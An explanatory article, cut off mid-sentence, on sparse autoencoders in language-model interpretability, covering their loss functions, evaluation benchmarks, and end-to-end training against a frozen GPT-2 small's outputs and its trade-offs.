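# Training sparse autoencoders end to end, and building interpretability losses into model training

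## Sparse autoencoders and the loss they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs mainly on language models. Normally, a developer first trains the language model to predict text, and someone then records its internal states and trains an SAE to reproduce them. The SAE's loss, the score that its training reduces, depends on how closely it reproduces those states and how few entries it uses, but not on what the language model goes on to do with those states. Some researchers have changed this method by training the SAE on the language model's outputs, retraining the language model to suit the SAE, or training the two together.

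### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer reads from one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The residual stream is 768 numbers wide in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often. Inside each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. The term "neurons" usually refers to the MLP's units.

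Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active tells you little about what the model has detected in the text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) also adopt as their hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A feature is a property that the model represents or uses, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Under superposition, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

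Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions and read them back. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The pentagon's directions are not perpendicular, so when one feature is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. But rare features seldom occur together, so this interference causes little error on average. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular.

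The residual stream does not even have neurons to start from. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to all its vectors and undid it in the weights that read them, the model would compute the same function in quite different coordinates.

It is less certain how well the toy picture fits real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Bricken and colleagues became more confident in superposition after their experiments, but they found features clustered in groups of related directions rather than evenly spread, and they doubt that every feature is a single direction.

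### The autoencoder and its loss

If an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, the task is to find the directions. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes from it a much longer vector $h$, with one entry for each unit of its dictionary. These units are its latents. From $h$ it then computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the standard version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it:

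$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive activation value. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the active directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, usually reported as a mean squared error (MSE). The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. The dictionary generally has many more latents than the input vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues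 tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on an MLP with 512 neurons.

A latent is only a candidate for a feature. Nothing in the loss guarantees that the two coincide.

The L1 penalty is an imperfect proxy for the number of active latents, which is the quantity one wants to limit. It grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it shrinks every activation and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Training could also lower the penalty by making the activations small and the decoder columns long, so Bricken and colleagues fix the columns at unit length. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

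Two later designs drop L1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. They penalise the number of active latents directly. This count has no usable gradient, so they estimate one from the values in a narrow window around the threshold.

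### Measuring sparsity and damage

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range. An SAE can have low L0 and low reconstruction error without explaining anything. With an unlimited dictionary, for example, it could assign one latent to every possible activation vector and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1.

A dead latent is one that has stopped firing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, but with them the share fell to 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues, using the same cutoff, found that about 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

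A small reconstruction error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a large error in one they ignore, but MSE does not distinguish the two. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main objection to the ordinary loss, arguing that an SAE may use much of its limited dictionary for structure in the data that matters little to the network.

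Researchers also measure how the SAE's reconstructions affect the model's predictions. They run the model, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue. The model's cross-entropy loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The cross-entropy gap is the increase in average loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

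Many papers rescale the gap into "loss recovered", where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. This scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scores 0.982, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

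KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions over the next token. For distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of", the original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7, "coffee" 0.2 and "water" 0.1, and that inserting the SAE changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693, about 0.085 nats. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ changes the result slightly, to 0.092 nats.

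Now suppose the actual next token is "coffee". The cross-entropy loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 1.20 nats, so by that measure the SAE has improved the model. The KL divergence is still positive, because the predictions differ from the original model's. KL is the more relevant measure when the goal is to explain a particular model rather than improve it.

### Why ordinary training is cheap

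In ordinary SAE training, the language model's activations can be computed in advance. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million stretches of text, saved the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that every batch mixed many contexts. They then trained the SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors without running the language model again. The SAE is a shallow network, and its gradient doesn't pass through the language model's layers. The same vectors can also be reused to train another SAE with a different width or penalty.

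Saving activations for reuse takes a lot of storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, needed about 100 TiB of disk to hold 8 billion activation vectors from a single site and layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers still found this cheaper than regenerating the data for each SAE. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, instead generated activations during training, because a token takes 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 as an activation vector. The activations went into a buffer that was reshuffled at every refill. In both approaches, the language model runs only forwards. A loss on the model's outputs takes more compute, because every training step must then run both forwards and backwards through the later layers.

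Training an SAE may still be expensive in absolute terms. Bricken and colleagues calculate that an SAE with 100 latents for each of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and they think it plausible that training an SAE for a large model could cost more than training the model itself.

### The SAEBench tests

Because neither reconstruction nor sparsity is the end goal, Karvonen and colleagues assembled SAEBench, a suite of tests that measure how useful an SAE's latents are. The right-hand column below comes from an audit of the suite, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed SAE for the model Gemma-2-2b, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (at the 95% level).

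| Test | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a simple classifier for a known concept when it may use only the k most relevant latents | 0.035 (k = 1); 0.012 (k = 5) |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far deleting a few latents rids a biased classifier of a false cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions | 0.031 (10 latents); 0.086 (500) |
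| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others | 0.083 (50 latents); 0.039 (500) |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one attribute and leaves others alone, e.g. Paris moves to Japan but its people still speak French | 0.075 (attribute changes); 0.004 (combined score) |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent ("starts with S") fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over part of its job | Not audited |
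| Automated interpretability | How well a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it | 0.016 |

SCR and TPP have a more serious problem than noise, which is that their scores can fall as an SAE improves. Chanin followed SAEs through training and found that, with 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. On synthetic data with known features, SCR at large deletion sizes fell as the SAE's true quality rose. Chanin advises against using either test, and a method supported mainly by them has little evidence in its favor. The most reliable test in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it did not reliably distinguish close variants of one SAE design.

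Some of SAEBench's findings still hold. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a hierarchy of nested dictionaries, reconstruct slightly worse than competing SAEs but score best on five tests. Without SCR and TPP, they still lead on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. This is decent evidence that ranking SAEs by reconstruction error can pick the wrong one.

### Faithfulness, and which weights change

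An SAE could do well on all of these tests and still misdescribe the model. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produces the model's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes faithfulness from interpretability, which is how well the description of a latent predicts when it fires, and from utility, which is how much the latent helps with some task. A latent may predict the sentiment of a text, or let a researcher steer it, even if the model does not use that latent to judge sentiment. A small cross-entropy gap does not establish faithfulness either, because the later layers might compute the same output from the altered activations in a different way. Templeton and colleagues, who extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, list the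 lack of a rigorous test of faithfulness among their main limitations.

There is partial evidence, though, and the ordinary loss makes some of it easier to trust. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where that latent is active. When they deleted the latent, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. This was an independent check, because the SAE's loss didn't use the model's output. The same result would be somewhat weaker evidence for an SAE trained on outputs, because that training selects for latents that affect the output.

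Every alternative to the ordinary method also requires the researcher to choose which weights to update. A gradient gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss. When an SAE is inserted into a language model, a loss on the final output produces gradients for the weights of both the SAE and the language model.

Ordinary SAE training updates only the SAE and leaves the model unchanged. Braun and colleagues also freeze the model in their end-to-end training, and they train the SAE to preserve the model's output distribution.

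Updating the model alone means either fitting it to a finished SAE or training it to be sparser without one. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on sparse models before they settled on SAEs, and concluded that the approach could not work. Their argument uses a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8 nats. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7 nats. Prediction loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The example is extreme and does not show how strong the effect is in a model with many neurons to spare, but it is a reason to doubt that sparsity alone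 will make a model interpretable.

Joint training updates both the SAE and the model's weights. Braun and colleagues cite a 2023 example by Tamkin and colleagues, who trained a language model's weights along with a codebook, a component much like an SAE's dictionary. Whenever the model's weights change, a better score can come from changes to the model as well as from a better description of it. The changed model may also predict text less well than the one the researchers set out to explain.

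## Training an autoencoder on the model's outputs: the GPT-2 experiments

The smallest change to ordinary training is to give the SAE a different loss and leave the language model as it is. Braun and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, tried this on GPT-2 small. An example with an activation of two numbers shows why they expected the new loss to matter.

### A two-number example

Suppose the first number is +10 or −10 and the second is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Their variances are 100 and 1. The later layers don't use the first number. When the second number is +1, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. When it is −1, the probabilities are swapped, and if it were 0, both would be 0.5.

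Suppose we train an SAE with a single latent on these activations. (A latent can't be negative, but it can carry a number of either sign if a constant in the encoder keeps it above zero and a constant in the decoder subtracts the surplus.) The average squared error is 1 if the latent carries the first number and 100 if it carries the second, so training with MSE makes it carry the first. The second number in the reconstruction is then always 0, and the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability whatever the input. The KL divergence from its original predictions is 0.51 nats, or 0.37 with the two distributions swapped. Training with a loss on the model's output instead makes the latent carry the second number, which reproduces the predictions exactly but raises the average squared error to 100.

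The conflict arises because latents are scarce. With two latents, a locally trained SAE would keep both numbers and lose nothing. Braun and colleagues accept that ordinary training would find the important features if the model used a small, finite set of them. They doubt that the set is small and finite in practice, because SAEs with larger dictionaries split their latents into increasingly specific ones (feature splitting). The data always has more structure for additional latents to represent. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues also complain that training on activations alone neglects features that have small values but strongly influence the output.

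### The three losses

The experiments compare three SAEs with the same architecture, a ReLU encoder and a decoder with unit-length columns. Let $a^{(l)}$ be the model's activation at layer $l$, $h$ the latents, and $\hat{a}^{(l)}$ the reconstruction. The original model's next-token distribution is $y$, and $\hat{y}$ is the distribution it produces when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The baseline is the locally trained SAE, with the ordinary loss in this notation:

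$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|a^{(l)}-\hat{a}^{(l)}\|_2^2 + \phi\,\|h\|_1$$

Here $\phi$ is the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the width of the activation. The basic end-to-end SAE replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the two output distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\,y) + \phi\,\|h\|_1$$

Nothing in this loss asks $\hat{a}^{(l)}$ to resemble $a^{(l)}$. The SAE could therefore reach the right output by the wrong route. It might, for example, learn a direction that exploits some transformation in a later layer that the original model doesn't use, or uses for another purpose. To make this less likely, a third loss also compares the activations in the layers after the SAE:

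$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\,y) + \phi\,\|h\|_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at a later layer $k$ when the SAE is in place, and $\beta_l$ sets the weight of the new downstream reconstruction term. This term leaves out layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can still drop parts of the activation there. In the code, Braun and colleagues also halve the KL term when they use this loss.

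### A gradient step through the frozen layers

A training step for the KL-only SAE begins with a normal run of the model on a passage of text, which gives $a^{(l)}$ and $y$. The SAE encodes and decodes the activation, and the later layers run again from the reconstruction to give $\hat{y}$. The backward pass then has to work out how a small change in the reconstruction would change the KL divergence. Let $z$ be the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and $J_k$ the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input. By the chain rule, the gradient where the SAE sits is

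$$g = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial \hat{a}^{(l)}} = J_{l+1}^{\top}\,J_{l+2}^{\top}\cdots J_{L}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z}$$

The weights of the later layers enter every $J_k$, so they affect $g$, but the optimiser doesn't update them. Gradients still pass through these frozen layers to the SAE.

From here the step is the same as in ordinary training, where $g$ would be $2(\hat{a}^{(l)}-a^{(l)})$, twice the reconstruction error. If latent $i$ is active and has decoder direction $d_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its value is

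$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} = g\cdot d_i + \phi$$

If this derivative is negative, adding slightly more of $d_i$ would reduce the KL divergence by more than it would increase the sparsity penalty, so training increases the latent's value. Otherwise, training decreases it. The gradient for the latent's encoder weights is this derivative times the activation, and the gradient for the direction $d_i$ is $h_i\,g$. A latent that is off for a token gets no gradient from that token.

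In the two-number example, the first component of $g$ is always zero because the first number never affects the output, so the KL loss gives the SAE no information about that number. The downstream term would provide some, because it adds an error signal at each later layer $k$, which flows back to the SAE through the layers in between.

Attention in the later layers lets the activation at one token also affect the predictions at later tokens, and $g$ includes those effects. Training therefore needs whole passages with their tokens in order, so it can't use the shuffled stores of separate vectors that reduce the compute needed for ordinary SAE training.

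### Fewer active latents for the same damage

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and the main experiments place the SAE on the residual stream just before the attention step of layer 6, counting from 0. The dictionary has 46,080 latents, 60 for each dimension of the residual stream. Braun and colleagues trained each SAE on about 410 million tokens (400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They varied the sparsity coefficient, then chose one SAE of each kind, with similar cross-entropy gaps, for closer study. They did the same at layers 2 and 10.

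| Layer | SAE | Gap (nats) | L0 | Live latents | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Local | 0.016 | 73.5 | 41,000 | 3 h 45 min |
| 2 | KL only | 0.020 | 33.4 | 22,000 | 12 h 24 min |
| 2 | KL + downstream | 0.015 | 36.2 | 18,000 | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 4 h 45 min |
| 6 | KL only | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 11 h 20 min |
| 6 | KL + downstream | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 11 h 24 min |
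| 10 | Local | 0.122 | 162.7 | 33,000 | 5 h 19 min |
| 10 | KL only | 0.131 | 62.3 | 25,000 | 10 h 12 min |
| 10 | KL + downstream | 0.144 | 70.2 | 25,000 | 10 h 20 min |

At layer 6, a gap of 0.145 nats raises GPT-2 small's loss from 3.139 to about 3.28. At that gap, the locally trained SAE uses 69.4 active latents per token and the KL-only SAE uses 27.5. The SAE trained with the downstream term uses 36.8, but its gap is smaller, so the comparison understates its advantage over the locally trained SAE. At layer 10, the SAE trained with the downstream term has the largest gap of the three, so part of its reduction in active latents comes at the expense of a higher loss.

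The result is similar if we hold L0 fixed instead. Near an L0 of 40 at layer 6, the gap is 0.228 nats for the local SAE and 0.099 for the KL-only one. For L0 values from 50 to 300, the gap for both kinds of end-to-end SAE is less than 45% of the gap for the local SAE. A smaller set of runs on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on short, simple stories, showed the same pattern.

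Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because an SAE trained to preserve the output distribution should do well on a measure of damage to the output. Still, an SAE trained this way does no more harm to the predictions than a local SAE while using fewer than half as many active latents. Braun and colleagues conclude that local SAEs must be learning features that are not maximally important for the model's performance. The SAE with the downstream term is better evidence for that conclusion than the KL-only SAE, whose efficiency might come partly from paths through the later layers that the original model doesn't use.

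Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and most training settings to suit the baseline, local SAEs, and then used the same choices for the end-to-end SAEs. In the comments on their forum post, *Identifying functionally important features with end to end*, they confirm that they put more effort into tuning the local SAEs. They also tried giving local training more compute, using a dictionary of 76,800 latents in one test and 800,000 samples in another. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and gap. However, all the SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty, so the experiments don't show how much of the end-to-end SAEs' advantage would remain against a TopK or JumpReLU SAE.

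The counts of live latents, meaning latents that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens, are weaker evidence. Up to a point, raising the learning rate lowers the count for every kind of SAE with little effect on the trade-off between L0 and gap. The end-to-end SAEs mostly had larger gradients during training, which may also lower the count. The saving in live latents also depends on what is held fixed. In the layer 6 pair with L0 near 40, the KL-only SAE has more live latents (25,000) than the local SAE (21,000).

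End-to-end training takes about 3.3 times as long as local training at layer 2, 2.4 times at layer 6 and 1.9 times at layer 10. The paper rounds this to a range of 2 to 3.5. The ratio falls because gradients pass back through fewer layers when the SAE is later in the model. Local training gets slower at later layers, which suggests that the local runs computed their activations during training. Reusing stored activations for many local SAEs would make the ratio higher.

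### How readable the latents are

An SAE could reduce its L0 by packing several unrelated properties into each latent, which would make the latents harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues checked for this with automated interpretability scores on about 200 random latents per SAE. They showed GPT-4 Turbo the five texts that activated a latent most and asked it to explain the latent. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 texts sampled from those that activated it strongly.

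They report this comparison for the local SAE and the SAE with the downstream term. At similar L0, the SAE with the downstream term scores lower on average by 0.01 at layers 2 and 6, and higher by 0.03 at layer 10. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the confidence intervals extend roughly 0.05 to 0.06 either side. At a similar gap, the SAE with the downstream term scores higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, which are both significant differences, and by 0.02 at layer 10, which is not.

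The local SAE in the similar-gap comparison has about twice the L0, and its disadvantage disappears when L0 is equal. This is probably because sparser SAEs have more readable latents and the loss itself makes little difference. Either way, the downstream SAE gains efficiency without becoming visibly less readable, at least on texts that activate a latent strongly. The test doesn't cover weak activations, and it doesn't show that the same is true of the KL-only SAE.

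At layer 6, the local SAE's decoder directions cluster more tightly than those of the other two SAEs, as one would expect if it splits features more finely. For each latent, Braun and colleagues found the most similar other decoder direction in the same dictionary and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The local SAE's average is 0.166 higher than the KL-only SAE's and 0.04 higher than the downstream SAE's.

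In some clusters, the local SAE divides features more finely than the downstream SAE. The local SAE has separate latents for "by" in "led by", "killed by", "Directed by", "stop by" and several other phrases, while the downstream SAE's latents in the same region respond to "by" or "from" across a broad range of contexts. Another region holds 67 local latents and 3 downstream ones, most of which fire at the ends of sentences and help predict openings such as "Moreover" or, in recipes, "Then". The pattern reverses for the marker that separates documents, where the downstream SAE has 48 latents and the local SAE has 2. The researchers picked these regions from a two-dimensional map of the latents, so the examples don't show how common the difference is.

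### Matching outputs with different activations

The paper's main warning is that inserting the KL-only SAE moves the activations at every later layer much further from the original model's than inserting the local SAE does, even when the two have a similar cross-entropy gap and their predictions are about equally close to the original. The later weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how those weights respond to an unfamiliar input.

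One cause is that the KL-only SAE's output is shorter than the original activation. Excluding the first token in each text, its length averages 67% of the original's at layer 2, 31% at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10, while the local SAE's output keeps at least 91% at all three. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each attention or MLP step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, so the step's input changes little when the vector shrinks. The L1 penalty shortens the output by shrinking the latents' values, and a KL loss does little to counteract this.

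The shortening is still a problem for an explanation, because each layer adds its own output to the residual stream at full size. If the reconstruction at layer 10 has 15% of the normal length, the next layer's output is nearly seven times as large relative to it as in the original model. Later layers therefore read a different mixture, even if the first layer after the SAE behaves as before.

Differences in length explain only part of the mismatch with the original activations. When Braun and colleagues rescaled all the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs matched the originals much better, but the relative pattern across the three SAEs stayed similar. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE also reproduce the direction of the activation at their own layer significantly worse than the local SAE does.

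These results support the concern that a small cross-entropy gap doesn't establish faithfulness. This might not matter for compressing the model's behaviour, but it is a serious problem for tracing a computation from one layer to the next, because unfaithful latents would describe a computation that happens only when the SAE is inserted.

### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random initial weights and the random order of its training samples. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed and looked for matching decoder directions. Two local SAEs learn similar directions, as do two SAEs trained with the downstream term. Two KL-only SAEs learn quite different directions, although they have about the same L0 and cross-entropy gap.

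The two-number example suggests how this can happen. If the latent reads the second number, its decoder can write that number back in the second position and any multiple of it in the first. The decoder direction could be proportional to (0, 1), (3, 1) or (−5, 1), and the model's predictions, and therefore the KL term, would be identical in each case. With unit-length decoder columns, the sparsity penalty would break this tie in favour of (0, 1), but a 768-dimensional activation leaves much more room for near-ties.

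A commenter on the paper's forum post suggested that, because most changes in direction hardly affect the output, the decoder directions might vary between seeds while the latents still fired on the same tokens. That would be a milder problem, because researchers could still trust a latent to detect something relevant. To test this, the commenter divided the number of tokens on which both of two latents fire by the number on which at least one does. This overlap between seeds was much lower for KL-only SAEs than for the others. KL-only SAEs trained with different seeds therefore differ in which tokens their latents fire on, as well as in their decoder directions.

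Some of the instability may come from imperfect training. At layer 2, the SAE with the downstream term achieves a lower KL divergence than the KL-only SAE, even though the latter is trained to minimise only KL and sparsity. *Identifying functionally important features with end to end* suggests that the intermediate losses may help training, or that better settings might remove the difference. KL-only SAEs also kept improving between 400,000 and 800,000 samples, when the other two kinds had levelled off. Runs with different seeds may have stopped at different, mediocre solutions, though it is not clear that better training would lead them to the same one.

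If two dictionaries share few latents but reproduce the output equally well, we can't tell from the output which of them contains the model's features. A KL-only latent is therefore a poor candidate for a feature without further testing. Agreement between seeds isn't sufficient evidence either, because local SAEs trained with different seeds learn similar latents, and these may reflect the structure of the data rather than the model's features.

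### What the downstream term repairs

Adding the downstream term removes most of the visible problems. In the later layers, the activations are about as close to the original model's as they are with a local SAE, and the latents are stable across seeds. Training takes almost the same time as with KL alone, because the later layers have to run anyway. The drawback at layer 6 is a higher L0, 36.8 instead of 27.5, and the gap is also smaller.

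Many of the resulting directions resemble those of the local SAE, but a second group is very different from anything in the local dictionary. The second group may contain features that ordinary training misses, but nobody can tell without a known list of GPT-2's features.

The term also brings back part of the original problem. Because it is a squared error, it rewards an SAE for keeping whatever varies most in the later layers, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may encourage less important features. In the two-number example, suppose the residual stream carries the unused first number to the later layers, and let $\beta$ be the total weight on their squared error. The loss is then 0.51 + $\beta$ with a latent for the first number and 100$\beta$ with a latent for the second. The second loss is lower only if $\beta$ is below about 0.005. Above that, training favors the unused number,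 as it did with MSE.

Real activations have different scales, so this threshold doesn't apply to GPT-2, but choosing the weight is just as much a matter of judgement. The experiments use a weight of 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10. Braun and colleagues did little to refine this loss and think other versions would probably do better.

At layer 10, the SAE with the downstream term did drop a prominent but unimportant direction. This direction, along which activations at that layer vary most, is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations at the first token of each text. The SAE reproduces the activation's component in this direction with a correlation of 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at all other tokens, where the local SAE does much better.

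To test whether the model's output depends on that component, the researchers replaced it at every token but the first with its value from an unrelated text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, less than the same replacement did for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions. The local SAE still preserved the component, and 593 of its latents are in a cluster whose directions point partly away from that component, compared with 2 of the downstream SAE's latents.

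This is good evidence that the mistake in the two-number example occurs in a real model. That mistake explains only a small part of the results, since the 591 extra latents are about 7% of the difference in live latents between the two SAEs at that layer. Layer 10 is also where the downstream weight was fifty times smaller, so the SAE could ignore such a direction most easily there.

The downstream term has another limit, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The SAE trained with this term reconstructs its own layer poorly, and at layer 6 its output has on average 56% of the original length. If the activations are closer to the original after a layer than before it, that layer must have added something different from what it adds in the original model. The difference could be harmless. For instance, a layer that normally erases some component would have nothing to erase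 if the SAE had already removed it. But the model could also be reaching a similar result through a slightly different pathway, which the term should prevent. A squared error on the layer's result can't distinguish these two cases.

The NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper adds a test on subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The secretary near the cars has". The researchers measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the incorrect one, and what percentage of that preference remains when an SAE's output replaces the activation. A score of 100% means no change on average. A higher score means the model prefers the correct form more strongly than before, which is also a departure from the original model's behavior.

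No kind of SAE is consistently best. Among the layer-6 SAEs with similar gaps, the local SAE gets 79.0% on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, the KL-only SAE gets 104.7%, and the one with the downstream term gets 95.5%. On sentences like the one about the secretary, they get 96.0%, 94.5% and 79.2%, in the same order. Braun and colleagues call the results inconclusive and see no obvious benefit from end-to-end training on these tasks, though they suggest that averaging over many more tasks might reveal one.

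They also kept only the latents with the largest effect on the verb and set the rest to their average values, using layer-6 SAEs with similar L0. The KL-only SAE needed comparatively few latents to preserve most of the preference, while the downstream SAE needed roughly as many as the local one. So only the KL-only SAE concentrated the relevant information for this task in a few latents, but its latents change with the seed.

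## Cheaper and alternative ways to train on a frozen model's behaviour

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training on GPT-2 small, and the difference grows with larger models and larger collections of SAEs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trains the SAE on MSE for nearly the whole run and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. Other researchers also leave the language model frozen but use a different signal from it, such as the gradient of its loss or the connections inside one of its layers.

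### A short fine-tune after ordinary training

The SAE first goes through ordinary training on shuffled activations. The fine-tune then works like end-to-end training, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Here α is the weight of the KL term. The squared error is computed at the SAE's own layer, while Braun and colleagues compared activations at later layers. An own-layer term discourages the badly shortened outputs that their KL-only SAEs produced. But it also still rewards the SAE for preserving prominent directions that the model doesn't use, which was their original objection to MSE.

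The two terms are on very different scales. Karvonen found that the MSE was 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. Braun and colleagues chose a fixed weight by hand for each layer. Karvonen instead recalculates the weight for every batch:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. If the MSE is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500. The KL term then contributes 500 × 0.4 = 200, and the total is (200 + 200)/2 = 200, the same as the MSE alone. Keeping the total the same matters for a ReLU SAE because the researcher has already tuned its sparsity penalty against a loss of that size. If the total doubled, the penalty would count for half as much and more latents would become active. L0 still drifted a little, so Karvonen added a rule that raises or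 lowers the penalty by 0.1% at each step to hold L0 steady.

The gradient calculation has to treat α as a constant. Since α is the MSE divided by the KL divergence, α × KL is just another copy of the MSE. If the gradient also passed through α, the loss would reduce to (MSE + MSE)/2, and the KL signal would cancel. With α held constant, the gradient is

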